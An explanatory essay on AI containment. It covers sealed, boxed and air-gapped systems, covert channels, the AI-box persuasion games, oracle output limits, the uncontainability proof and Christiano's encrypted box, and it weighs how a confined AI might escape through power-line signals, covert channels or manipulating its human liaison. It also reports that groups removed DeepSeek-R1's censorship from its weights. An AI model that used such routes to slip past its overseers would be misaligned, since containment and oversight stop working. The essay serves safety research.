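# Whether a sealed AI system can still be reached: reading, addressing and influencing a model whose interfaces are cut off

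## What is cut and what remains when an AI system is sealed

A sealed AI system still has power and keeps running its program, but it has none of its designed inputs or outputs, such as a keyboard, camera, screen, network cable or robot arm. The question is whether anyone outside could still reach it, whether by finding out what it is computing, telling it something, or affecting what it does.

People in AI safety have also considered the opposite direction, whether a sealed AI could reach the outside world. In the LessWrong forum thread *Isolated AI with no chat whatsoever*, the poster imagines a superintelligent AI running on a computer with no screen and no connection to other machines, and asks whether it might still get out or cause harm. The poster, who admits to not being a physicist, guesses that the AI could vary the current in its power cable until the cable worked as an antenna,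 or drive its hardware so that the machine's faint noises resembled speech. Both guesses start from the sound observation that removing the parts meant for communication leaves the rest of the computer in place. This also helps someone outside who wants to get in, because the memory chips still hold numbers and the building's owner can open the case.

Containment is the effort to keep a possibly dangerous AI system from affecting the world, so any channel that remains open after the system is sealed is a potential leak. But that channel may also be the only way for overseers to check on the system.

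### How a language model runs, and when it does not

The systems at issue today are mostly large language models, programs that learn from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Such a model consists of its weights, the stored numbers that training sets and that determine how the model computes. While processing an input, the model also produces temporary numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out. A forward pass is one run of the model from its input to its next output.

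*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) uses the example prompt "Michael Jordan plays". Software cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a table in the weights turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. In this example, attention carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Feed-forward layers combine the two names into a representation of the athlete and add an association stored in the weights, that he plays basketball. Attention carries this association to the last position, where the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Basketball" gets a high probability, and the program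 picks it.

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the step inside the stack is a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the vector at some position after layer ℓ, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are the contributions of the attention part and the feed-forward part. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by one more matrix of weights to get a score for each token, and converts the scores into probabilities. Every h, a and m is an activation. The weights are part of the functions that compute a and m, and a forward pass does not change them.

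The first term of the sum, h_0, is the vector for an input token. Without a token, the first layer has nothing to add to, so it follows from the design that a plain language model with no input computes nothing. A single marker that opens a text is enough, but a person or a program has to supply it.

The model also does not think about the last request while it waits for the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model retains nothing from one call to another. Commercial chatbots seem to remember partly because their software puts earlier text back into the prompt. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) attributes the difficulty of giving such systems a lasting identity to this lack of memory.

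The usual word for this, "stateless", can mislead. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, applies it only to the weights, which stay frozen in use, and distinguishes three places where a deployed system keeps information: the weights, the text currently in the prompt, and outside stores such as logs and user profiles. During a run, the model also holds a lot of temporary state, because it caches vectors for every earlier position. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links back to earlier positions feeding into a single prediction at the 101st token, and they estimate that frontier systems are at least 20 times as large as that model. Anyone with access to the memory can read this temporary state until the run ends and the operator clears it.

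Sealing a plain language model therefore leaves either a file at rest or a self-feeding loop. A file at rest is the model's weights stored on a disk. People can copy, inspect or alter the file, but there is no ongoing reasoning for them to reach. In a self-feeding loop, the model's output becomes its next input, so it runs without a user. Ordinary text generation already does this on a small scale, because the program appends each new token to the text and runs the next pass on the longer text. If the user is cut off halfway through an answer, the passes continue until the model produces a stop marker or the program reaches a length limit. To keep the model going for days, someone has to set up the program beforehand to restart it on its own output. A model can also take in only so much text at once, so the program will have to drop or condense old text as it goes. What a model writes under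 those conditions has to be found by experiment.

Strictly speaking, only the loop is a sealed system, because only the loop runs. Other kinds of program can run without a prompt, such as a simulated creature in a simulated world, but they too use each state as the input to the next.

### Sealed, boxed and air-gapped

A channel is any physical process by which a state on one side of a boundary changes a state on the other. Typing on a keyboard is one example, and heat passing through a wall is another. Writers on isolated computers use several words for closing channels, with different meanings.

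An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and outside networks. The definition in Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007), a reference document for internet engineers, still allows people to move data across the gap by hand. That definition mentions only physical connection, and one participant suggested adding "or wirelessly" to it on a mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate issuers agree on security rules. Josefowitz (2022) replied, in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, that overcoming the separation should require physical manipulation. The trade publication TechTarget uses the term more loosely in *air gapping*, where it covers machines that share a rack but not a network, and even "logical" air gaps, where encryption and access rules separate systems on the same network. None of these definitions excludes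 people in the room, so an analyst at an air-gapped terminal can still chat with the model on it.

Boxing means running an AI on an isolated computer with few, narrow channels to the outside. A boxed system becomes a sealed one when the last of those channels is cut. The Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* describes an AI cut off from the world "save for limited communication with its human liaison". Much of the worry is about that communication, since a clever enough system might persuade the liaison to let it out. The AI Box Experiment, a game people have used to explore this danger, depends on such a channel because it is a text chat in which one player takes the part of the AI and tries to talk the other, the gatekeeper, into releasing it.

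| Condition | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Network connections to the outside | Screens, keyboards, users on site, data that people carry in and out |
| Boxed | All but a few narrow channels | Usually a text exchange with one person or a few |
| Sealed | Every designed input and output | Power, the hardware and its side effects, what training put into the weights |

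An argument about one row doesn't necessarily apply to another. A boxed AI might persuade someone to let it out, but that is no reason to think a sealed one could. Likewise, the safety of a sealed AI is no reason to think an air-gapped one with a hundred users is safe.

### What the cut leaves behind

Operator access is, in practice, the most important thing that remains when a system is sealed. Whoever holds the hardware can read or change the weights and activations directly, without the model's cooperation. Unless the machine computes on encrypted data, every number in the sum above is at some point in memory in a form the operator can copy, though understanding the copy is harder. Anthropic has trained models to turn activations into ordinary sentences, but warns that the sentences can be wrong.

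A working processor also draws current, warms up, gives off weak radio waves and makes a little noise, and these physical side effects vary with its workload. When one of them carries information, it is a covert channel, which here means any channel that nobody designed to carry information. NIST's *covert channel*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines the term more narrowly, requiring two cooperating parties within one system and a breach of that system's security policy. NIST's *covert timing channel* describes a typical case, in which one program varies its use of a shared resource and another detects the change in its own response times. If a long delay stands for one and a short delay for zero, the first program can send the second any message.

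Requiring cooperation is too strict for a sealed AI, because an outsider with the right instruments can pick up effects that nobody meant to send. TechTarget's *What is air gapping?* mentions a demonstration in which continuous waves beamed at a computer reflect off screens, keyboards and other components and carry information back. Such demonstrations show that information can get out of some hardware, but they are no evidence that anyone could recover a model's reasoning from the hum of its power supply, which would be far harder.

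Sealing also leaves intact what the system learned beforehand, which the weights hold as what Lin calls a lossy compression of the training data. A sealed model could keep writing about its makers, or about the debate over boxing AI, for as long as its loop ran, but it would not learn whether any of the people involved had since changed their minds.

Outsiders may still know enough about a sealed system to predict its output. With a copy of the weights and the starting text, they can run the same computation on another machine. However, the program usually picks each token by a random draw from the model's probabilities. Unless the outsiders also know the random numbers, their copy will give the right probabilities for the first token but soon produce a different text. If the program always picks the most likely token, the copy should follow the original closely.

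The remaining kinds of access are available to different people. Whoever possesses the machine has operator access. Anyone near enough with suitable equipment can observe its side effects. Prediction requires only knowledge, so people can do it without possessing the machine or being near it, and guarding the machine doesn't prevent it.

### Four kinds of reach

"Reaching" a sealed system can mean four things, and a system may be open to one while closed to the rest. Reading the system means learning about its internal states, for instance from a copy of its memory. Changing it means altering those states or the weights. Exchanging messages with it means getting content into its processing as content and getting back an answer that depends on what went in. The fourth is influence without a signal, where the system acts on a prediction of someone although nothing passes between them at the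 time. A driver who slows before a blind bend because oncoming cars tend to cut the corner is responding to people she can't see, based on what she learned on other days. A sealed AI that had learned a lot about people could in principle do the same, but it is harder to say whether anyone outside could make use of that.

Changing a system is different from sending it a message, as DeepSeek-R1 shows. In the official app, this Chinese model refuses political questions, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, or gives the party line. According to Lin, the censorship is partly in the weights and partly in filters around the app. Anyone can download the weights, and independent groups have altered them. One approach was to find and remove the parameters most closely associated with censorship. The groups report that the edited models answer the sensitive questions and largely keep their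 scores on standard tests.

The removal changed the model's behaviour a great deal without telling it anything. It is an edit to a file, and the model need not be running at the time. A user who types a request to discuss Tiananmen frankly does send the model a message, whether or not it complies, because the words become activations that affect the reply while the weights stay the same. Other groups retrained R1 on uncensored answers, which falls somewhere in between. Training runs text through the model, but it leaves a lasting change in the weights and no text that the model could look up later.

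Someone who holds a sealed machine may therefore be able to alter the system at will but have no way to talk to it. To send a message through the same access, they would have to write something into the activations that the model processed much as it processes a sentence, and they would need evidence that this had happened.

A machine's "mind" here means its internal states and reasoning, whether or not those states are conscious. Lin holds that language models have no phenomenal consciousness (felt experience). Beckmann and Butlin leave the question open, and argue that it can be worth working out which mind-like states belong together even if none of them is conscious.

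Their way of sorting the candidates also bears on what a seal encloses. They distinguish the model (the abstract function that the architecture and weights define) from a physical instance (particular hardware running it) and a virtual instance (the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware). Sealing one machine does not affect the model, and copies of the same weights elsewhere can still answer the public. A single processor can also serve several conversations in parallel, and successive steps of one conversation can run in New York, then Texas, then California. Unplugging the server in Texas would interrupt that conversation without sealing it. For the seal to hold, every step of the conversation has to run on hardware inside the boundary.

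## The isolated computer with no output: safe but useless?

Programmers worried about confining software long before anyone proposed confining an AI. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) begins with a customer on a shared computer who wants to use a program that someone else owns, and has to give it confidential data. The customer needs a way to make sure the program doesn't pass the data to that owner.

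According to Lampson, the program can injure the customer in two ways, by failing to do what its owner promised or by leaking the customer's data. Wrong results leave evidence that the customer can use to demand compensation, whereas a leak generally leaves no trace. Lampson knew of no general technical remedy for wrong results short of certifying the program, so he wrote about leaks. But much of the harm people fear from a boxed AI would come through the answers its builders want from it, which confinement in Lampson's sense does not address.

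### Why Lampson counted channels that nobody designed

Lampson's strictest rule, total isolation, forbids the program to call any other program. The program must also keep nothing in memory between jobs, and a plain language model nearly meets this condition if its operator clears the machine after each run. These two rules would be enough to confine a program, but Lampson found total isolation "quite impractical". A working program needs the supervisor, the part of the operating system that allocates files, memory and processor time, and the supervisor also serves the machine's other users.

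That sharing makes leaks possible. The owner has to see a bill for the program's use, and the program could encode information in the amount. It could also signal to a second program by changing the computer's speed, as in NIST's covert timing channel. Lampson counted covert channels like this one because information theory shows that a suitable code can get a message through any channel whose effect isn't zero, though perhaps very slowly.

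To close these channels, Lampson proposed that the customer specify what goes into them and that a trusted supervisor enforce this, for instance by slowing the program down or adding needless disk accesses. But this requires a list of the channels, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. He admitted that his own examples were only the ones he could think of.

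Enforcement can also be expensive. For customers who could accept a small leak, he suggested limiting how much each covert channel could carry. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983) set numerical thresholds for covert channels. A channel counts as high-bandwidth if it carries more than 100 bits (ones or zeros) per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. A channel that carries less than one bit per second is acceptable for most purposes. Wherever possible, administrators should also be able to log the use of any channel faster than one bit every ten seconds. Slow channels are allowed partly because the measures that throttle a covert channel often slow the computer for its legitimate users too.

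The harm a given leak rate can do depends on what leaks. At one bit per second, a one-megabyte photograph would take about three months to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take little more than four minutes.

### The box on the sea floor

Lampson's customer wants the program's results, whereas *Isolated AI with no chat whatsoever* asks about a superintelligent AI that gives nobody any results. One commenter imagines a strong AI on a computer with no output systems, inside a lead box at the bottom of the ocean. The commenter presumes that people could contain it, but adds that "you might as well skip the step of actually making the AI". Several others ask more bluntly why anyone would build a machine they never meant to hear from.

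One participant defends the question as a search for an upper bound. If an AI could escape from the strictest box anyone can devise, every looser box would fail too. That reasoning is sound, but if the strictest box holds, that is no evidence that looser ones would. Another commenter would rather study the most secure systems that someone would have a reason to build.

A more practical objection is that sealing the finished machine does nothing about the period when the AI was nearly finished and still connected. This commenter points out that complex programs never work at first, so programmers would spend a long time testing unfinished versions of the AI and interacting with them. Even after it is sealed, isolated hardware has measurable side effects. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, a set of course slides on Lampson's paper, lists power consumption among the covert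 channels.

On the sea floor, the machine is also out of its overseers' reach. Whoever can haul up the box has operator access, but until someone does, nobody can read the memory or find out whether the program has crashed. A locked room on land could cut off the same inputs and outputs and still let staff open the case, although according to one reply, a person who looks inside might find a message waiting.

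### Why use might bring the danger back

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, accept that isolation can work. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. Such an AI would be "safe, but useless", because its builders want it to cure cancer or invent new technology, which it can't do without affecting the world.

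They then suppose the AI is allowed to talk to one person, Alice. If people could produce the new technology by themselves, they wouldn't need the AI, so Alice will almost certainly have to carry out steps she doesn't fully understand. The AI then acts on the world through her, using her as its "arms and legs". Yudkowsky and Soares think a clever enough AI could probably manipulate Alice too, but their argument doesn't depend on that, because she can be loyal, careful and impossible to bribe and still build something whose purpose she has misunderstood.

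The argument depends on Alice not understanding what she is doing, but for some requests she can understand enough. Suppose she asks for the two prime factors of a 600-digit number. Finding them may be beyond any human or existing computer, but multiplying them to check the answer takes an instant. Only one pair is correct, so the AI may fail to find it but can't choose a different correct answer that suits its own ends.

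If she asks for a cancer drug instead, she can check that the formula describes a possible molecule and test the drug on cells. But she can learn its effects after ten years only from patients who have taken it that long. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking a superintelligence's invention to understanding a machine built by aliens who have a strong incentive to trick us. The comparison seems fair for a drug or a new kind of reactor, but not for prime factors, because that check works the same way whoever supplied the numbers and whatever they wanted.

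So not every use of a boxed AI gives up the safety of the box. Answers that people can check easily and completely are an exception, though most of the benefits that Yudkowsky and Soares mention don't come from answers of this kind. And a check can show only that an answer is correct. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on large numbers being hard to factor, so Alice could do a great deal of damage with a pair of correct factors.

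Yudkowsky and Soares also call the debate rather quaint, because AI companies now make every effort to connect their models to the internet and let them run code.

### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky devised the AI Box Experiment in 2002, after hearing people insist that they could always say no to an AI that asked to be released. He played the AI himself, in chats that lasted at least two hours. In March he played against Nathan Russell as gatekeeper and promised to pay Russell $10 if he couldn't persuade him to let the AI out. In July he played against David McFadzean for $20.

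The full rules came after those two games, which had only a time limit and a promise of secrecy, though Yudkowsky says he followed the AI player's rules in them anyway. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper anything of real value or threaten him outside the game. A release counts only if the gatekeeper actually decides to let the AI out, so tricking him into typing the words isn't enough. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including flat refusal, but has to keep talking until the time is up. If he asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that he has received one and decide what any test of it shows. Both players must agree before either reveals anything beyond the outcome.

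*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the longer paper *Thinking Inside the Box* by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, says Yudkowsky was released in three of five attempts. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports a loss by another player. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports winning once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper. In the discussion under *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, a commenter claims to have never lost as gatekeeper.

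Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He deliberately published no transcripts, so nobody else can judge whether the same conversation would have worked on a trained guard. He also didn't choose his opponents at random, since his policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. The gatekeepers also knew that letting him out would harm no one. On the other hand, a real AI might have months instead of two hours and be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky. The games refute the claim that nobody with a firm resolve would ever give in, but they are poor evidence of how often people would.

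### How much a few yes/no answers can carry

If conversation is the danger, operators can allow less of it. *Thinking Inside the Box* deals with oracles, AIs designed only to answer questions. Its companion paper concludes that boxing an oracle is worthwhile but isn't enough to make a superintelligent one safe. A good box removes the physical escape routes. People with opposed values could also agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately, but they would disagree about what an AI acting freely in the world should do.

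Among the further restrictions that *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests is allowing only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined". How much could an AI convey in this way? A single yes/no answer distinguishes two possibilities, and each further answer doubles the number. After k answers there are

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^k

possible sequences. Twenty answers give 2^20 = 1,048,576, or about a million. Adding "undetermined" as a third option raises the total to 3^20, about 3.5 billion. If the oracle may give a probability to three decimal places, each answer has about a thousand possible values, and two of them carry almost as much as twenty yes/no answers.

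Twenty yes/no answers can form about a million different messages, enough to spell any sequence of four letters but not every sequence of five. An oracle that gave only twenty such answers couldn't use them to send out a copy of itself or the plans for a machine. This limit holds however intelligent the oracle is, provided that the answers are all that gets out.

The answers can do much more if people have already prepared the options to choose from. Suppose that a laboratory holds a million compounds in numbered tubes and uses the twenty answers to decide which one to make in bulk. The oracle can then select any of them, including a nerve poison if there is one. Even one bit may be enough to cause harm, since an engineer who asks whether a dam will hold and gets a false "yes" may not evacuate the town below it. Capacity limits how finely an AI can choose among the outcomes that people have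 set up, but the harm depends on what those outcomes are and how readily people act on the answer.

Narrowing the input helps less, according to the same paper, because a superintelligence might deduce a huge amount from any question. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter imagines an AI that deals with the outside world only through a chessboard. It could still learn something about its opponents from their moves.

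The paper also proposes checking a random sample of answers. Operators would ask only questions that they could solve themselves, given enough time. They would choose which answers to verify after the oracle had given them all, so that it couldn't behave well only on those. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers were all correct, the operators could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than three in a thousand of the rest were wrong. That would be reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but if the oracle told one lie in a million answers, at the moment when it mattered most, the sample would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it.

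### Using the AI only a few times

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, proposes to ration the use of a boxed AI. His title refers to the moment at which an AI begins to work against its owners. He assumes that every use carries some risk of catastrophe and that no precaution can bring it down to zero. If the risk is p per use, and the uses are independent, the chance of getting through n uses without a catastrophe is

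(1 − p)^n

If each use carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of failure, the chance of completing 1,000 uses without one is about 90 per cent. It falls to 37 per cent at 10,000 uses and is close to zero at 100,000. A product that answers millions of requests a day could never run at this level of risk, but Turchin thinks that a few very hard problems might need only a limited number of answers. Operators could also reduce the number of uses by having the oracle write a weaker, specialised program, such as one that searches for drugs, and using that instead.

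The difficulty is knowing p. To be 95 per cent confident from testing alone that the risk was below 1 in 10,000, operators would need about 30,000 runs without a catastrophe, thirty times as many as the ration allows. It is also doubtful that the runs would be independent, because an AI that was waiting for a good opportunity would behave well until it got one. Turchin doesn't apply his arithmetic to an oracle far beyond human intelligence, which he writes would be unsafe to run even once, whatever the question.

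### Can anyone prove a program harmless?

Overseers would not need rationing or sampling if they could certify a program as safe before letting it act, a remedy that Lampson left aside. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no general method can do this for every program. The proof builds on the halting problem, which is to tell whether a program will finish or run for ever. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can do so for every program and every input. The paper shows that a perfect detector of harm could be used to solve the halting problem, and therefore cannot exist.

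1. Suppose that someone has written Harm(R, D), which takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm humans.
2. Choose any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, carries out HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. Running T on I harms nobody in itself, because T has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T finishes. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never gets as far as the harmful routine.
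4. Give HaltHarm, with T and I as its input, to Harm. The answer "harmful" means that T finishes, and "harmless" means that it doesn't.
5. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every T and I. Since nothing can do that, Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from harm to containment by defining a controller that lets a program run if it is harmless and stops it otherwise. They assume that a superintelligent program could simulate any other program and could perform some harmful operation. Its controller would have to decide whether the program is harmful, which Harm can't always do, so no controller can work in every case.

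"In every case" is a strong requirement. A program that prints the number seven and stops is obviously harmless, and the theorem leaves open whether overseers could settle the question for one particular AI. They could also use a controller that blocks every program it can't prove harmless. It would never let a harmful program through, although it would stop many harmless ones. The paper's definition of containment excludes this solution because it requires the controller to let harmless programs act.

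The theorem also doesn't show that a computer can't be physically isolated. In fact, step 3 treats T as harmless because T is cut off from the world. A machine with no actuators and nobody reading its output also has no operation equivalent to HarmHumans(), so the assumption that leads from harm to containment fails. Alfonseca and colleagues mention putting an AI in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, but they object that complete isolation would forgo the AI's benefits. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection to the concrete.

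The paper acknowledges that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, but never zero. People already run billions of programs without proof that none of them will start a nuclear war, and they feel safe enough. The paper considers it far from obvious that they could feel equally safe with a superintelligence.

### RAND's case for imperfect safeguards

Security engineers are used to defences that can fail. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise a report for the research institute RAND, whose hypothesis is that reliable safeguards are feasible even against a superintelligence. They claim that mathematics and physics limit what any attacker can do, however intelligent, and that engineers can use those limits to build defences that may not be perfect but can slow an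 attack, increase the resources it needs and make it more likely to be noticed.

In their main example, two people exchange a secret message while a superintelligent AI tries to intercept it. As the AI's assumed abilities grow, the two move their keys offline, shield their equipment, and finally resort to a one-time pad. This is a string of truly random numbers, at least as long as the message, which they share beforehand and use only once. Without the pad, every message of that length fits the scrambled text equally well, so greater intelligence doesn't help an interceptor work out which one was sent.

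People are easier to get past than random numbers, but Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and that a failed attempt may expose the AI. They suggest requiring several people to authorise anything important. Suppose four people must all agree and each has a 60 per cent chance of giving in, the rate in Yudkowsky's five games. If their decisions were independent, all four would give in about 13 per cent of the time. The real figure could be considerably higher, because an argument that persuades one colleague might well persuade the next.

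*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomes the emphasis on using several people but finds the technical safeguards weak. Air gaps didn't stop Stuxnet, a computer worm, and human attackers have already defeated many of the other measures. Repeated security reviews also take years, which people might not have if AI improved quickly. The commentary distinguishes containing an AI at its source, as a box does, from stopping it where it tries to do harm. The RAND report covers the second approach and aims to protect power grids, computer networks and other infrastructure from an AI that may already be loose. If that worked, it would also protect against AIs whose owners had never considered boxing them.

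Vermeer and Heitzenrater say their hypothesis still needs testing. *Planning and Preparedness*, which sets out RAND's research questions on advanced AI, likewise includes the question of which practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

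## An AI run under encryption

The one-time pad in RAND's example hides a message from an AI. Engineers can also encrypt the AI itself using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run calculations on data it cannot read.

Hayes (2012) explains the idea with an example in which Alice gives Bob a file of encrypted numbers and Bob adds them up without learning what any of them is. The total is also encrypted, so only Alice, who has the key, can read it. For many years people regarded a general method of this kind as a fantasy. In 2009 Craig Gentry, then a graduate student at Stanford, found a scheme that allows any calculation on encrypted data. Cryptographers call this fully homomorphic encryption.

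### Adding two numbers without reading them

Suppose Alice wants Bob to add 3 and 4. They work modulo 10, keeping only the last digit of every result, so 13 becomes 3.

1. Alice picks two random keys, 5 and 9, and adds one to each number. 3 + 5 = 8, and 4 + 9 = 13, which becomes 3. She gives Bob the 8 and the 3.
2. Bob adds them. 8 + 3 = 11, which becomes 1, and he gives the 1 back.
3. Alice adds her keys, 5 + 9 = 14, and subtracts the total from Bob's answer. 1 − 14 = −13, and adding 20 to get back to a single digit gives 7, which is 3 + 4.

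Bob learns nothing from the 8, because every digit has some key that would turn it into an 8.

This masking is only an illustration, and it fails as soon as Bob has to multiply. 8 × 3 = 24, which becomes 4, but 3 × 4 = 12 should become 2. Writing m for Alice's numbers and k for her keys shows what went wrong:

(m₁ + k₁)(m₂ + k₂) = m₁m₂ + m₁k₂ + m₂k₁ + k₁k₂

The two middle terms mix keys with the numbers, so Alice can't remove them with her keys alone. Real schemes can both add and multiply, and those two operations on ones and zeros are enough to run any program. Many also have a public key that anyone can use to encrypt, and a separate secret key for decrypting. Their secrecy is weaker than the toy scheme's, because someone without the secret key could in principle work out the hidden numbers, though as far as anyone knows this would take impossibly long.

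### Christiano's box

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano (2010) proposed using such a scheme to hold a superintelligent AI. He imagines a program called Hal that may be hostile to people but is clever enough to design an AI that isn't. He also assumes, optimistically, that researchers can automatically test whether an AI is friendly, meaning safe for people. Homomorphic encryption usually protects someone's data from the computer that processes it. In Christiano's box, Hal is the data, and the encryption protects the computer and everyone around it from Hal.

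| Stage | What the host computer has | What the holder of the secret key has |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | The public key, and encrypted copies of Hal's code and of data about the world | The secret key, well away from the host |
| Running Hal | Working memory that looks random | Nothing new |
| Testing Hal's answer | The encrypted answer and an encrypted verdict, with Hal already deleted | One decrypted bit, pass or fail |
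| After a pass | The new AI, still encrypted, and its encrypted message | The message in readable form |

If the answer fails the test, nobody decrypts anything further. The people who set up the box start with Hal's code unencrypted, which is a weak point if the code itself is dangerous to have. *FHE can't save us*, a forum post arguing against cryptographic boxing, describes a version that also encrypts training and evaluation, so a model that fails its safety criteria never exists unencrypted.

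Christiano argues for the box by contradiction. If running Hal had an effect on the outside world that an observer could detect with a feasible amount of calculation, such as a telltale pattern in the power supply, the observer could distinguish an encrypted Hal from an encrypted harmless program. Nobody can do that if the scheme is secure, so a secure scheme rules out any such effect. The covert channels that worried Lampson are still there, since the processor still draws current and warms up, but they carry the by-product of arithmetic on random-looking numbers. Hal also can't signal by working faster or slower, because the host can't tell what the encrypted values are and has to go through the same list of operations whatever they are.

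The encryption also cuts Hal off from the outside. Hal gets only data that someone has encrypted for it, and its code never runs directly on the processor, where it might exploit a bug in the operating system.

None of this makes the decrypted answer safe. Christiano calls the friendliness test the weak point of his scheme. One commenter doubts that anyone could prove that an AI built by a hostile superintelligence is friendly. Christiano replies that Hal could be required to supply the proof and a computer could check it, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The proof would need a formal definition of "friendly", however, and a computer can check the proof's steps but not whether that definition matches what people meant by the word. Christiano admits that this may be as hard as the original problem. His box works better for a task like factoring a large number,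 which has a single answer that a program can verify.

The secret key also needs guarding. A thief who copied it, or a curious key holder, could read everything in the host's memory. Christiano also worries that a computer using the key gives off radiation that depends on it. If Hal's data about the world included sensitive enough recordings of this radiation, Hal might work out the key. Christiano suggests doing the calculations that use the key on a quantum computer, or shredding the key and using a further cryptographic technique to reveal only the final message.

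The proof also doesn't cover mistakes in the software, and a bug that decrypted the wrong value would open the box. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points, here in a great many dimensions) are too hard to solve in any reasonable time. Nobody has proved this, and a superintelligence might find a faster way to solve them. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* describes an attempt to do without such assumptions, but the schemes it relies on run only on quantum computers.

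For overseers, the main drawback of encryption is that it removes most of their operator access. The staff who run the host can copy all of its memory without learning anything about what Hal is doing, and an activation reader needs unencrypted activations. The key holder could decrypt the memory for them, but they would then see whatever Hal had chosen to put there, which the box was meant to prevent.

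### Six minutes for one pass

Christiano called the schemes of 2010 very inefficient. Current schemes are much faster, though still slow. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) presents Themis, a system that runs Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, on encrypted text. In a test on a single Nvidia H100, a processor common in AI data centres, Themis took about six minutes to process 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. It was 4.51 times as fast as an earlier method, THOR, which took 1,651.9 seconds, about 27 and a half minutes. Judging by its rated speed, an H100 would need about a hundredth of a second to process the same input without encryption, so encryption makes the process tens of thousands of times slower.

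Those six minutes cover one forward pass. The next pass needs the vector for the token just picked, but the host can't see which token that was. A user could decrypt each token and send it back encrypted, but a self-feeding loop has no user, so the host has to look up the vector using encrypted numbers, which introduces small errors. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) rearranges the table of vectors so that tokens with similar meanings are next to each other. If an error shifts the look-up by a place or so, the model gets a related token instead of an arbitrary one.

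Other groups are working on speed. *Cachemir* (2026) uses a cache to avoid recomputing the earlier positions in a text, and tests this on GPT-2, TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) and Llama 3 8B. *TurboFHE* (2026) automatically divides encrypted inference among several processors. Encrypted inference on the largest models is still a long way off, however. Beckmann and Butlin put frontier systems at no less than 20 times the size of Llama 3 70B. If the time grew in proportion to size, one such pass with Themis on one H100 would take about 18 hours for a model 20 times as large.

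Christiano's box would need even more computation, because Hal's own code would have to be encrypted as well. Systems like Themis hide a customer's text from a company that already has the weights, so the host multiplies encrypted numbers by ordinary ones. Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes considerably more work. A company that considered an unused AI "safe but useless" would probably consider an AI that took a day to produce a word almost as useless.

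### When nobody has the key

Suppose someone destroys the secret key while the program is running. The computation continues because the host never needed that key. People in the building can still copy the memory, but no one can decrypt the copy.

Encrypting a message to send in takes only the public key. If the program has a place for new input, anyone with that key can encrypt a sentence and put it there, and the program will process it as a sentence. The sender will never learn the result, because any reply stays encrypted. A sealed program has no place for new input. The host could still overwrite numbers in its memory, but because the code is encrypted too, nobody could tell what the numbers represented, and changing them would almost certainly damage the program instead of conveying a message.

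These blind changes are easy to make. In the toy example, Bob can add 2 to the 8 he received and get 10, which becomes 0. Subtracting the key, 5, then gives −5, which becomes 5. Bob has turned Alice's 3 into a 5 without knowing either number. The people who run the host can also switch the program off without a key.

Destroying the key also doesn't prevent prediction, because anyone who kept an unencrypted copy of the program and all its inputs can run that copy to learn what the encrypted one is computing.

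In *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a thought experiment he credits to the physicist Daniel Gottesman. A woman has some encrypted emails and the public key, but not the secret one. She has her brain copied into a program, encrypts the program with the public key, and lets the host run it together with the emails. Inside the encryption, the simulated woman can read the emails in plain text, but she can't tell anyone outside what they say, because getting the answer out would take as long as breaking the encryption.

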